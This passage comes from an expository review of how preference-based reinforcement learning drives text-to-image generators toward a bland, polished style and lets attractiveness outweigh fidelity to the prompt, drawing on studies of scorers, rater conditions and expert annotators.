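A second experiment deals with most of this problem. The researchers added the learned vector to DanceGRPO and left its other settings unchanged. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and tonal spread from 0.259 to 0.437, both above the base model's figures. Face similarity returned to the base model's level. The HPS score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, losing more than four-fifths of the gain from training. Weaker optimisation for HPS may account for part of the recovery, but that alone wouldn't explain why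 the results were more varied than the base model's.

In another study, 20 evaluators each compared unlabelled pictures from all five generators for 100 ordinary prompts. They picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time. Its lead was largest on detail, where it got 61.7% of the votes, and much smaller on natural and harmonious colour, where it got 29.0%. On GenEval, it scored 0.636, a little below the base model's 0.663 but far above the collapsed generators' 0.522 and 0.517.

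### Scoring a batch instead of a picture

Rewarding each picture separately may be what reduces variety, so another remedy is to reward sets of pictures. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely a collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones. FID compares the average and spread of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from each collection, and a lower score is better. A thousand beautiful but nearly identical airliners would get a poor FID, because real photographs of airliners vary much more.

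FID normally needs about 50,000 images and gives one number for all of them, so it doesn't measure how much each image helped. To get around this, Li and colleagues keep a pool of 5,000 generated images, replace 50 of them with new ones from the same categories, and recompute the pool's FID. The 50 new images all receive the same reward, based on that result. Training reinforces the batches that improved the pool most, and every ten steps the current generator makes a new pool.

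They tested this on SiT, which generates pictures of ImageNet categories such as "lion" or "balloon" instead of following written prompts. SiT began with an FID of 8.30. Training on ImageReward, which scores each picture separately, raised it to 34.26 and produced similar-looking images with strange rainbow patterns. Training on the batch reward lowered it to 5.77. Training on FID should improve FID, so a better sign is that the distance also fell, from 230 to 165, when the researchers measured it with a different network.

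The evidence on variety is more mixed. Coverage, which measures how much of the real images' range the generator covers, rose from 0.870 to 0.895, while recall, a similar measure, fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The generator seems to have made better individual pictures and kept most of its variety, but not broadened it. This is still a large improvement on the ImageReward run. Longer training made the results worse again, with the FID back up to 6.04 by step 500. Li and colleagues attribute this decline to using a shorter denoising process in training than in testing.

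This reward measures closeness to a chosen set of real images and doesn't use human preferences. Using it with written prompts would require a reference set for requests that have no fixed category, such as a minimalist café with a croissant. Whoever chose the reference images would also determine the generator's range of styles.

A commercial system already uses a simpler batch reward. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the generator. They train it partly on how good the resulting pictures are, and found that it can settle on one safe, high-scoring "house style", so they added a reward for visual differences between the pictures in a group. When they reduced the weight of this reward too far during training, variety quickly collapsed, so they kept the reward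 active throughout. This fits the style calculation above, in which variety lasts only as long as the objective rewards it.

### Whether pooling tastes makes pictures bland

Style collapse explains how a generator comes to favour one look, but not why that look is bland. In its 2025 release post, Krea attributes the blandness to developers combining the votes of people with different tastes. More and broader data help with lettering, anatomy and fidelity to the prompt, where there is a right answer, but for aesthetics the company calls mixing tastes "almost adversarial". Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A generator trained on either user's votes could easily please that user, but the combined votes represent a taste that neither of them has.

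To see how this could happen, suppose half the voters are fashion lovers and half are minimalists, and each group scores three kinds of picture as follows.

| Picture | Fashion lovers | Minimalists |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 2 | −2 |
| Minimalist drawing | −2 | 2 |
| Polished illustration | 1 | 1 |

The polished illustration is neither group's favourite. Against the fashion photograph, it wins 27% of the fashion lovers' votes and 95% of the minimalists', or 61% overall. It also wins 61% overall against the minimalist drawing. A single preference model fitted to all the votes will score the illustration about 0.45 points higher than the other two. If the base model makes all three equally often, 98% of its output will be polished illustrations after training with β = 0.1.

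The result depends on how strongly people dislike each other's favourites. If each group scored the other's favourite at 0 instead of −2, the illustration would win 27% of the votes in one group and 73% in the other, and the three pictures would tie. Pooling votes produces blandness when voters dislike the other group's style more than they miss their own. That may well be true of aesthetics, but confirming it would take data from real voters.

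The obvious experiment is to train copies of one generator, some on a single person's votes and one on everybody's, and then ask each person which copy they prefer. The McAllister paper includes a generator trained on one author's votes, but no copy trained on pooled votes to compare it with. Krea's main evidence is its own product, FLUX.1 Krea, which it developed with Black Forest Labs to follow a deliberately chosen taste. According to Black Forest Labs, it matched FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model, in human preference tests. This shows that a generator with a distinctive look can do well with voters, which counts slightly against the theory that combined votes favour blandness. But it can't show that a narrower choice of raters caused this result, because the two generators differ in other ways.

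*The rise of opinionated models* compares images that FLUX.1 Krea and an OpenAI model made from an AI model's descriptions of three photographs. OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet followed its description more closely, but the author much preferred Krea's. In the portrait and the street scene, OpenAI's versions were shiny and Krea's looked more like snapshots. The comparison is a useful illustration of the two looks, but with only three photographs and one judge, it is weak evidence about how either arose.

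Krea has a commercial interest in the theory. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* reported that the July 2025 announcement promised pictures with no "AI look" and no blown-out highlights, and that businesses could license the model. Krea has since built its own generators and sells access to them. One of these, the editing model Krea 3, costs $0.06 per high-resolution image, according to Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes*.

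Krea has also changed its answer to pooled taste. In 2025 it and Black Forest Labs promoted FLUX.1 Krea as an "opinionated" generator. In the launch post for Krea 2, Krea (2026) complains that most image models aim for something "polished, safe, and nice", but says it now wants its technology to be "unopinionated". Krea 2 is supposed to cover many styles, and users steer it with reference pictures, choosing how strongly each one influences the result. Both approaches avoid giving everyone the same compromise, but Krea 2 is meant to follow each user's taste instead of one chosen by the developer.

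Krea 2 still learns from combined votes, but from far fewer people. In the preference stage, Lee and colleagues first train it on a large set of synthetic picture pairs, then only on votes from in-house staff who know the generator's strengths and quirks. The reinforcement learning stage then uses four rewards, for aesthetics, fit to the prompt, lettering and correct structure. The aesthetic reward comes from a model trained on the data from the preference stage.

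As a side effect, training on pairs could also narrow a generator's range. It often made the generator less likely to produce either picture in a pair, though the likelihood of the rejected one fell faster. If the preferred picture was better than the generator's usual output, this moved the generator away from good pictures too. The generator drifted from what it had learned in pre-training, and fine-grained artifacts appeared late in the process. Lee and colleagues added a term to the training objective to limit the drift.

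### Causes that come before the votes

Training on ratings can produce this look. Chen and colleagues measured the same generator before and after training on HPS, and the loss of variety appeared afterwards. But a finished product may have become glossy earlier in training. Lee and colleagues found high saturation and texture problems in versions of Krea 2 that had not yet reached the preference stage. Fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked images made the pictures more attractive and helped reduce both problems.

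The AI look may also come from the training images. Lee and colleagues found that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in pre-training biased the generator's output, so they built classifiers to remove such images. They used aesthetic scorers only to discard extremely poor images, because these scorers can treat deliberate blur as a defect. If other developers select training images with a scorer that gives high scores to soft textures and bright scenes, their generators will tend towards the AI look before anyone votes on their output. Strong guidance can have a similar effect, because high guidance settings cause oversaturation. Chen and colleagues' tonal measure draws on work by Sadat, Hilliges and Weber on removing this oversaturation.

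User complaints aren't enough to separate these causes. Some people dislike the grain in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5, and others are nostalgic for DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI generator. In its 2025 post, Krea likewise regrets the loss of the "messy genuine look" of early models. These are reports of taste, and they concern different things, since grain is nearly the opposite of gloss. To find out whether training on ratings was responsible, someone would have to compare each generator's pictures from just before that training with those from just after it, and outsiders rarely have access to both versions of a commercial model.

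## Why attractive images win over faithful ones

An image can be both attractive and faithful to the prompt. But when one image looks better and another follows the prompt more closely, raters who cast a single overall vote must weigh the two qualities against each other, and an image that lacks a requested object can win if it is attractive enough.

### How beauty pays for an omission

Suppose the user who asked for coffee, a croissant and a folded napkin gets two pictures. One is plain and complete, and the other is more polished but has no napkin. A preference model trained on earlier votes adds 1.0 points for the extra polish and subtracts 0.6 for the missing napkin. The polished picture therefore scores 0.4 higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will win about 60% of the time.

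These voters do care about the napkin. Including it would have raised the polished picture's win rate by 13 percentage points, to 73%, but the picture wins most of the time even without it.

Training then enlarges the margin, as it did with the café styles. If the base model makes the two pictures equally often, a model trained perfectly with a distance penalty makes the polished one 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.1.

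A polished picture with the napkin would score even higher, so perfect training should eventually favour it. Suppose the base model makes such a picture only 2% of the time.

| β | Plain, with napkin | Polished, no napkin | Polished, with napkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

The share of pictures with a napkin falls from 72% to 58% and then recovers, but real training may never reach the recovery. When 2% of images are polished pictures with a napkin, about six in ten groups of 24 images contain none, so those groups give training none to reinforce. A napkin might also spoil the tidy composition that earns points for polish. And if the preference model doesn't detect the napkin, polished pictures get the same score with or without one. Training then leaves their ratio unchanged, and 93% of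 polished pictures will lack a napkin however long it continues.

Some raters favor attractive images over faithful ones because their instructions tell them to. The guidelines used to train evaluators in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) rank correct shapes and aesthetic quality above a match with the prompt for most tasks. They make an exception for an image that clearly matches the text better, has only slightly worse shapes and contains nothing disturbing. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a preference dataset whose annotators ranked images on both quality and match with the prompt, with quality taking precedence. A user study in *ReNO* (2024) let raters decide for themselves, asking which image they would prefer given their "personal tradeoff between faithfulness and aesthetics". A preference model that learns from such votes to give high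 scores to images that omit parts of the prompt may be predicting its raters correctly.

### Training on votes alone

Ban and colleagues tested what happens when a preference model is the only reward. They used 5 million Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026, and removed careless voters and poor prompts before training. The preference model is the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B with an added output that gives a single score.

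They trained FLUX.2-dev on this score alone and, in a separate run, on PickScore alone. They did the same with Ideogram 4, a generator known for good lettering. Every 30 rounds, up to round 150, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generator's pictures with the base model's for 1,000 prompts from Arena users. It saw each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 provided a second opinion. These are the win rates over the base model, from the best checkpoint of each run:

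| Generator | Preference model | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Arena | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 33.4% | 40.3% |

The 50.7% is effectively a tie (95% interval 48.0% to 53.3%), and choosing the best checkpoint on the test prompts slightly inflates it. The judges disagree about which preference model was worse for FLUX.2-dev, but neither found a clear improvement. Ideogram 4 lost badly even though all its runs combined preference training with a reward for correct text, which the researchers added after finding that post-training damaged its lettering.

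Gemini also judged prompt fidelity and aesthetics separately. In both FLUX.2-dev runs, the win rate for fidelity dropped below 50% and kept falling as training continued. In the run on Arena's preference model, aesthetics remained as good as the base model's or better. Ban and colleagues conclude that a single score lets gains in easier qualities, such as aesthetics, compensate for losses in fidelity. The napkin example would produce the same pattern when the generator can't easily produce both qualities or when omissions barely affect the score.

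A FLUX.2-dev generator rewarded for fidelity alone won only 36.6% of comparisons, and its pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the judge was Gemini, whose instructions listed fidelity to the prompt first among seven criteria. Arena's voters get no such list. Ban and colleagues tested only the generators trained on combined rewards with live voters, so nobody knows how the preference-only versions would have done on Arena. Those versions might have beaten the base model, since the reward came from Arena's voters. If so, voters would have been accepting the loss of fidelity, perhaps without noticing it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

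Similar experiments on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, include human votes. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained it on HPSv3 for 1,000 steps. Its HPSv3 score rose 33%, while its fidelity fell about 14%, as measured by a vision-language model that answered questions about each prompt. They also trained a generator on PickScore and fidelity together, and collected 1,899 votes comparing it with six others. This jointly trained generator won 55.9% of votes against the base model, 56.2% against a generator trained on PickScore alone, 63.0% against the one trained on HPSv3 and 95.5% against one trained on ImageReward.

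If the Bradley-Terry formula holds here, the base model would roughly tie with the PickScore generator, beat the HPSv3 one about 57% of the time and beat the ImageReward one about 94% of the time. With around 300 votes per comparison, chance could explain the 57% but not the 94%. People clearly disliked what training on ImageReward had produced, so at least that generator had exploited a weakness in its scorer. The votes don't show whether missing objects or some other fault put people off.

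The loss of fidelity also varies with the generator and the scorer. When the same team trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, fidelity fell by only 1.1%, and a Gemini judge picked the trained model's images over the base model's 60.8% of the time.

### What people's votes follow

To measure how often raters choose the prettier but less faithful image, researchers would need to find pairs in which one image looks better and the other matches the prompt better, then count which image raters preferred overall. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a suitable dataset of 918,315 annotations, in which people judged the same pairs for aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall preference.

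Correlations are less direct evidence. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 open generators. One person rated each pair overall and on six specific qualities. The overall rating correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, anatomy, artifacts and composition, but not with "object adherence", meaning whether the requested objects are there.

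This fits the idea that omissions lose an image few votes, but it doesn't show that raters ignore the prompt. The study defined composition as whether objects had the positions and directions the prompt described, which is also part of prompt fidelity. The weak correlation for objects could also arise if most pairs contained everything requested, because a quality that hardly varies can't explain many votes. Because the same person gave all seven ratings, liking an image overall may have raised its other ratings. The raters' profession probably matters less, since college students' ratings on a subset of the pairs correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88.

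In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings followed object adherence much more closely than people's did. If newer vision-language models do the same, Gemini would have penalised FLUX.2-dev's omissions in the Arena experiment more heavily than voters would.

Raters do sometimes reward fidelity. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) shows pairs of attractive images from a public preference dataset in which raters chose the more faithful one. One prompt involved two portals, and the losing image had only one. The examples were selected, so they show that raters can penalise an omission but not how often they do.

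Public rankings also give mixed evidence. *Arena-T2I Hard* measured the fidelity of 11 leading closed generators on 310 difficult prompts and concluded that a high Arena ranking does not predict fidelity. Some cases support this conclusion. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on Arena but fourth of the 11 for fidelity, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on Arena but tenth for fidelity. However, the correlation between Arena score and fidelity across all 11 is about 0.69, or about 0.49 without the generator that came last on both. Better generators tend to make images that are both more attractive and more faithful, so a ranking can follow fidelity fairly well even if voters sacrifice fidelity for attractiveness in close contests.

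Long prompts make omissions harder to catch. The 310 prompts average about 430 words, which takes nearly two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In two examples, even the strongest generator missed 10 to 17 of around 70 requirements. Most requests are much shorter. In a random sample of about 10,000 Arena prompts, the median was 393 characters, though one in 20 exceeded 1,750. Arena voters submit their own prompts, so they should know what they wanted, while a paid annotator has to read someone else's. In either case, a vote for an incomplete picture doesn't show whether the voter accepted the omission or never checked for it.

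### Beauty as a measure of quality

Beauty can affect a vote even when the question is about something else. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The researchers asked for some rankings by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference, then compared only the two real faces in each set, which should have been about equal in technical quality.

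Under both instructions, people tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, though the effect was smaller when the question was about quality. The raters had no prompt to check, so this experiment concerns beauty and technical quality rather than prompt fidelity.

The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Generated faces that people found more attractive led less attractive real ones by 124 points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of votes. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. But the first comparison also had a larger gap in attractiveness, 34 points on a 100-point scale compared with 10 in the second.

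Preference models show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the images with five preference models. "Attractive" correlated most strongly with the scores of four of them, including PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. The exception was ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

Another test used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", so making the face more attractive made the image less faithful to the prompt. The ReNO method searched for starting noise that raised the HPSv2.1 score, without changing the generator's weights. Faces from the generator PixArt-α had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 out of 1 before the search and 0.87 after 20 steps. HPSv2.1's reward for an attractive face outweighed any penalty for ignoring the prompt. The attractiveness values are a network's predictions,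 but the change is too large for small errors to explain.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found similar behaviour with other kinds of ugliness. They had a vision-language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for features such as poor lighting, blur, clashing colours or negative emotion. Generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The researchers then gave each scorer the rewritten caption and checked whether it preferred the picture that fitted better. Another vision-language model judged the fit, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

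| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 were both trained from CLIP. CLIP did well, so the prompts weren't too difficult for this kind of network, and training on preferences seems to have made it less sensitive to them. HPSv3 did worse than chance. Guo and colleagues point out that its developers trained it only on pairs where annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, which removes most evidence of unusual taste.

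The bias also appears with real photographs. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects, such as grain and motion blur, from photography sites. For each, they generated a clean picture of the same content. Given a prompt that described the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

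Few users ask for ugly pictures, and when a prompt doesn't mention style, choosing the more attractive image is usually harmless. These tests are useful because they separate attractiveness from faithfulness to the prompt, which ordinary preference data mix together. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* proposes separating them in the training data too. Ordinary pairs have one prompt and two images, so a preference model can often predict the winner from looks alone. The paper instead pairs one image with two prompts, so the model must identify which prompt the image satisfies and can't use attractiveness to do it, since the image is the same for both.

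### Whether scorers undervalue detail

*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) argues the opposite, that scorers give the prompt too much weight. According to the paper, CLIP and the preference models built on similar networks give unfairly low scores to richly detailed pictures. A short prompt can't describe everything in a good picture, so a scorer that rewards a close match treats the extra detail as a mismatch.

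They express this with an approximate formula for CLIP's score:

score ≈ shared information / √(information in prompt × information in image)

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. A picture that shows all 4 and adds 5 more scores 4 / √(4 × 9) = 0.67. If it adds 12, the score drops to 0.50. A sparse picture that shows only 3 of the 4 and adds 1 scores 0.75, higher than both complete pictures. If real scorers behaved this way, training would favour sparse pictures over detailed ones.

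To test scorers, Ba and colleagues started with pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, in which a person had already chosen a winner. They had a language model add detail to each prompt and used a more advanced generator to make a third picture from it, which they treated as the best of the three. CLIP scored this third picture higher than the human-chosen winner 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. But the better generator may also have raised the third picture's scores, which could have hidden a penalty for detail.

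Another of their results avoids this problem because both sets of pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, one from simple prompts and one from enriched prompts. The enriched set had a higher aesthetic score but a lower CLIP score (0.326 against 0.340), as the argument predicts. Its ImageReward score was also 0.04 lower, a substantial drop compared with the 0.10 the generator gained from training on ImageReward. PickScore fell by 0.02, which is tiny compared with the 0.69 gained from training on PickScore. The objection therefore applies somewhat to CLIP and ImageReward but very little to PickScore.

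Ba and colleagues built new scorers that place the enriched picture first 100% of the time, which mainly shows that they learned the rule behind the labels. The scorers may just be recognising pictures from the more advanced generator. On the original pairs, the best new scorer matched the person's vote 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

Their user study is more convincing. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts, judging both how well each picture expressed the prompt and how appealing it looked. They preferred a generator trained on one of the new scorers to its base model 70.9% of the time, and to a generator trained on PickScore 61.7% of the time. The new scorer's only input is the image, not the prompt, so the generator won a comparison that was partly about fidelity after being rewarded for appearance alone.

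Training did not lower the generator's CLIP score, a rough measure of how well pictures match their prompts, which was 0.340 before and 0.342 after. A strong generator can evidently learn to make more attractive pictures without dropping what the user asked for, at least on this test set, where many prompts are short and leave little to omit.

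## How viewing time, question format and expertise change ratings

The scorers in these experiments were trained on votes from people working under very different conditions. Some judged images made from their own ideas, while others followed written rules or answered on a phone in a few seconds. These conditions affect which faults raters notice and which ones they can report with their votes.

### Who the raters were

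Pick-a-Pic's raters were volunteers whom Kirstain and colleagues found through social media. By the time the paper appeared, 6,394 people had made almost a million choices. The raters wrote their own prompts, and the team banned anyone who voted unreasonably fast.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a slower process with trained workers from an annotation company. The workers first rated each picture on three seven-point scales, for overall quality, match with the prompt, and correct, realistic appearance. They also ticked boxes for specific faults, and reported body problems such as wrong limbs in about 21% of pictures. They then ranked the four to nine pictures made from each prompt.

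The HPS scorers come from a series of datasets called HPD. The first used the choices of people on Discord, a chat platform. For the second, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 contractors. A table labels them "Expert", but the text describes them as average annotators with no special training in art. Only one person ranked each group of four training pictures, so the 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 separate rankings. For the third version, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair. Annotators qualified by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 choices.

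Phone apps reach far more people. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) used the crowd platform Rapidata to collect over 2 million votes in a few days from 144,292 people in 145 countries. *GameLabel-10K* (2024) describes a mobile game whose players label pictures instead of watching advertisements.

Arena's visitors cast one overall vote for each pair. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), that vote covers visual quality, realistic motion, consistency over time and fit to the prompt on the video leaderboard. Other arenas collect more detailed ratings. Alibaba's AI Arena, for example, has separate criteria for general quality, accurate subjects and style, and uses more than 200 evaluators from different professions, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

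| Collection | Described by | Raters per training pair or comparison | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | the user who wrote the prompt | not given | none |
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | one annotator, with a quality check | not given | "legal market prices" |
| HPD v2 | Wu and colleagues | 1 | not given | withheld |
| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 9 to 19 | averages of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds for two example pairs | not given |
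| Rapidata | Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | 26 | 12.5 seconds for a session of up to three questions | not given |
| Arena | Ban and colleagues | the user who wrote the prompt | not given | not given |

The times behind the two HPDv3 averages range from about one second to 23 seconds. The averages are also a rough guide at best, because the paper describes the answers to these examples as guesses about which picture was synthetic, although annotators were instructed to give a preference.

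None of these descriptions gives the size of the pictures on screen, which affects how easily raters can see small faults. The scoring model may also get less detail than the raters did. HPS v2 takes pictures 224 pixels wide and divides them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. When a 1,024-pixel picture is shrunk to that size, a hand 60 pixels wide becomes about 13 pixels wide, smaller than one patch. This may be one reason HPS barely distinguished clean pictures from faulty ones in the test by Hong and colleagues.

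### What raters notice with more time

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure the effect of viewing time, before today's diffusion models. In *HYPE*, they flashed real and generated images at people for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds and asked which were real. The exposure shortened after correct answers and lengthened after mistakes, until it settled near the shortest time in which people could tell the difference. For faces from StyleGAN, the best generator tested, this was 439 milliseconds on one dataset. For two weaker generators, it fell to 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure used.

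A second version of the test had no time limit, and it separated the two weak generators. People misjudged 10% of the images in one generator's test and 4% in the other's. But they misjudged about half the images in the StyleGAN test, which is no better than guessing. If people can't tell StyleGAN's faces from real ones with unlimited time, 439 milliseconds can't simply be the time they need to do so. The timed group judged 450 images and learned after each one whether they had been right, so they may have improved at the task.

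*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports a much larger experiment with newer generators. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors to a public website made about 540,000 judgments. After the first five images, the site randomly assigned each picture a viewing time. People correctly identified 72% of the AI images with one second of viewing, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty.

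Extra viewing time helped people spot some faults more than others. The researchers divided faults into anatomical ones such as extra fingers, stylistic ones such as waxy skin, and functional ones, where an object could not work or its parts didn't fit together. After one second, accuracy was lowest for pictures with functional faults, at 55%, compared with 59% for anatomical and 60% for stylistic faults. Between one second and unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional faults and 11% for each of the others. A cup handle that doesn't meet its cup is a functional fault, so raters who vote quickly are especially likely to miss it.

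These viewers knew that some of the pictures were fake and were looking for signs. Someone choosing the nicer of two café pictures has less reason to inspect a handle, so the accuracy figures probably overstate what raters notice during ordinary voting. However, the researchers had also chosen the most realistic pictures they could make, which lowers the accuracy figures.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found a similar pattern without controlling viewing time. The 165 participants judged sets of 20 images and got 54% right. Their fastest answers were close to chance, and their slower answers were more accurate. Since participants chose how long to look, those who took longer may have been more careful or more skilled.

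Slower raters can also give lower scores. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) asked four groups of paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, each screened differently, to rate the realism of the same 200 pictures from 1 to 5. Half the pictures were real and half were generated. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

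| Screening | Median time per task | Agreement | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, location | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location, skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Amazon's "Master" workers | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

The slowest group's ratings showed a gap of 1.93 points between real and generated pictures, about twice the fastest group's 0.97. The groups differed in skill as well as speed, so making the fastest workers wait another 13 seconds might not have the same effect. To test this directly for preference data, researchers could show comparable raters the same pairs for randomly chosen lengths of time and count how many votes changed.

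### How the question changes the answer

The format of a question limits which faults raters can report, even if they notice others. For its preference question, Rapidata showed two pictures without the prompt and asked "Which image do you prefer?" Raters therefore couldn't mark a picture down for leaving out something the user had asked for, such as a napkin. In separate questions, Rapidata asked which picture was more plausible, with fewer odd or impossible things, and which better matched a caption.

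The ranking of the four generators depended on the question. Flux.1 always came first, but DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 swapped places, with DALL-E 3 second for preference and last for plausibility. The differences were modest. By the Bradley-Terry formula, DALL-E 3 would win about 52% of votes against Stable Diffusion 3 on preference, 56% on match with the caption and 49% on plausibility. Of these two, a generator trained only on preference would therefore learn to imitate DALL-E 3, which raters found slightly less plausible.

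HPD v2 is another dataset whose written instructions put a picture's looks ahead of its match with the prompt. One example in Wu and colleagues' annotator guide uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head". One picture gave the cat elf ears instead of horns, and the other was blurry and badly distorted. The guide ranks the picture with elf ears first, and tells annotators to rely more on the prompt when two pictures are similarly appealing. HPDv3's shorter instruction warns annotators not to consider only the match between text and image. The apparent human weakness for beauty in HPS scores may therefore come partly from annotators following these instructions.

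Rating scales give noisier answers than comparisons, but as Otani and colleagues point out, a comparison can't show whether the winner is good or just better than a bad opponent. Scores on a fixed scale avoid this problem and can be compared with those of generators released years later, but they depend heavily on wording. With ordinary five-point labels, agreement among raters was 0.18 for image quality and 0.07 for match with the prompt. More precise labels raised these to 0.39 and 0.26. The image quality question also changed, from general quality to whether the picture looked AI-generated, so the labels may not account for all of the gain on that question.

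Even with precise labels, agreement was low on hard prompts. It reached 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for match with the prompt on ordinary photo captions, but fell to 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, whose prompts include long texts, rare words and misspellings. The workers also spent less time on each DrawBench picture, a median of 14 seconds instead of 18, though they had more to check. They earned $0.05 per picture however long they took.

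Raters check a picture more closely when they have to mark the prompt word by word. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) describes a form on which raters label every word "aligned", "unsure" or "not aligned", and compares it with a side-by-side choice and a five-point scale for consistency with the prompt. In the café example, a rater would have to label "napkin", whereas a side-by-side vote would record nothing about it. But raters cannot use the form to mark a loose handle or an unrequested scribble, because neither corresponds to a word in the prompt. The form is also slow, since one of the 430-word prompts in *Arena-T2I Hard* would need 430 labels for each picture.

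The effect of a tie button depends on who is rating. It helped in Pick-a-Pic's pilot, but *GameLabel-10K* dropped the option because some players chose a tie even when one picture was clearly better. Pick-a-Pic's raters were volunteers who wanted better pictures of their own ideas, whereas the players rated pictures only to avoid advertisements.

### Whether experts see more

The best-documented study of professionals, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), gave them far better conditions. It paid ten graphic designers about $90 an hour to compare posters, logos and other designs from four generators. The designers saw each prompt for 20 seconds, or until they had finished reading it, before the pictures appeared. They could zoom in and had no time limit, but were advised to spend about two minutes on each evaluation.

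Even so, the designers often disagreed. In panels of five, the average designer voted with the majority 74% of the time, where random voting would give 62.5%. The figure was 79% for panels of five drawn from HPD v2's ordinary annotators, who compared pictures from that dataset's four best generators. The designers may have agreed less because graphic design leaves more room for taste than those pictures did, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise reduces agreement. Agreement also depends on how much the generators differ in quality. In HPD v2, annotators agreed on 65% of comparisons between two versions of Stable Diffusion, but on 93% between the better of these and the much weaker GLIDE.

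The designers agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly and least about whether colours went well together. The best existing scorer, HPSv2.1, matched the majority's choice 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small network trained on the designers' judgments reached 61%.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for factions with opposing tastes, such as the fashion lovers and minimalists in the earlier example. They counted cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, but the designers' votes produced one for only 6% to 15%, so the researchers conclude that there were no factions. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because when two factions each vote consistently, the larger one wins every comparison and no cycle appears. The result therefore doesn't rule out Krea's theory that pooled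 tastes lead to bland pictures.

The designers agreed slightly less about faults than about preferences, the opposite of what we would expect if expertise mainly improved people's ability to see faults. When asked whether each picture contained minor or major "hallucinations" (content that departed from the prompt), the two panels had agreement scores of 0.14 and 0.17, compared with about 0.19 for their preference rankings. One designer flagged 3% of pictures as major failures, and another flagged 26%. Much of the disagreement was about whether a departure was minor or nothing at all, so the designers may have seen the same things but had different thresholds for calling them faults.

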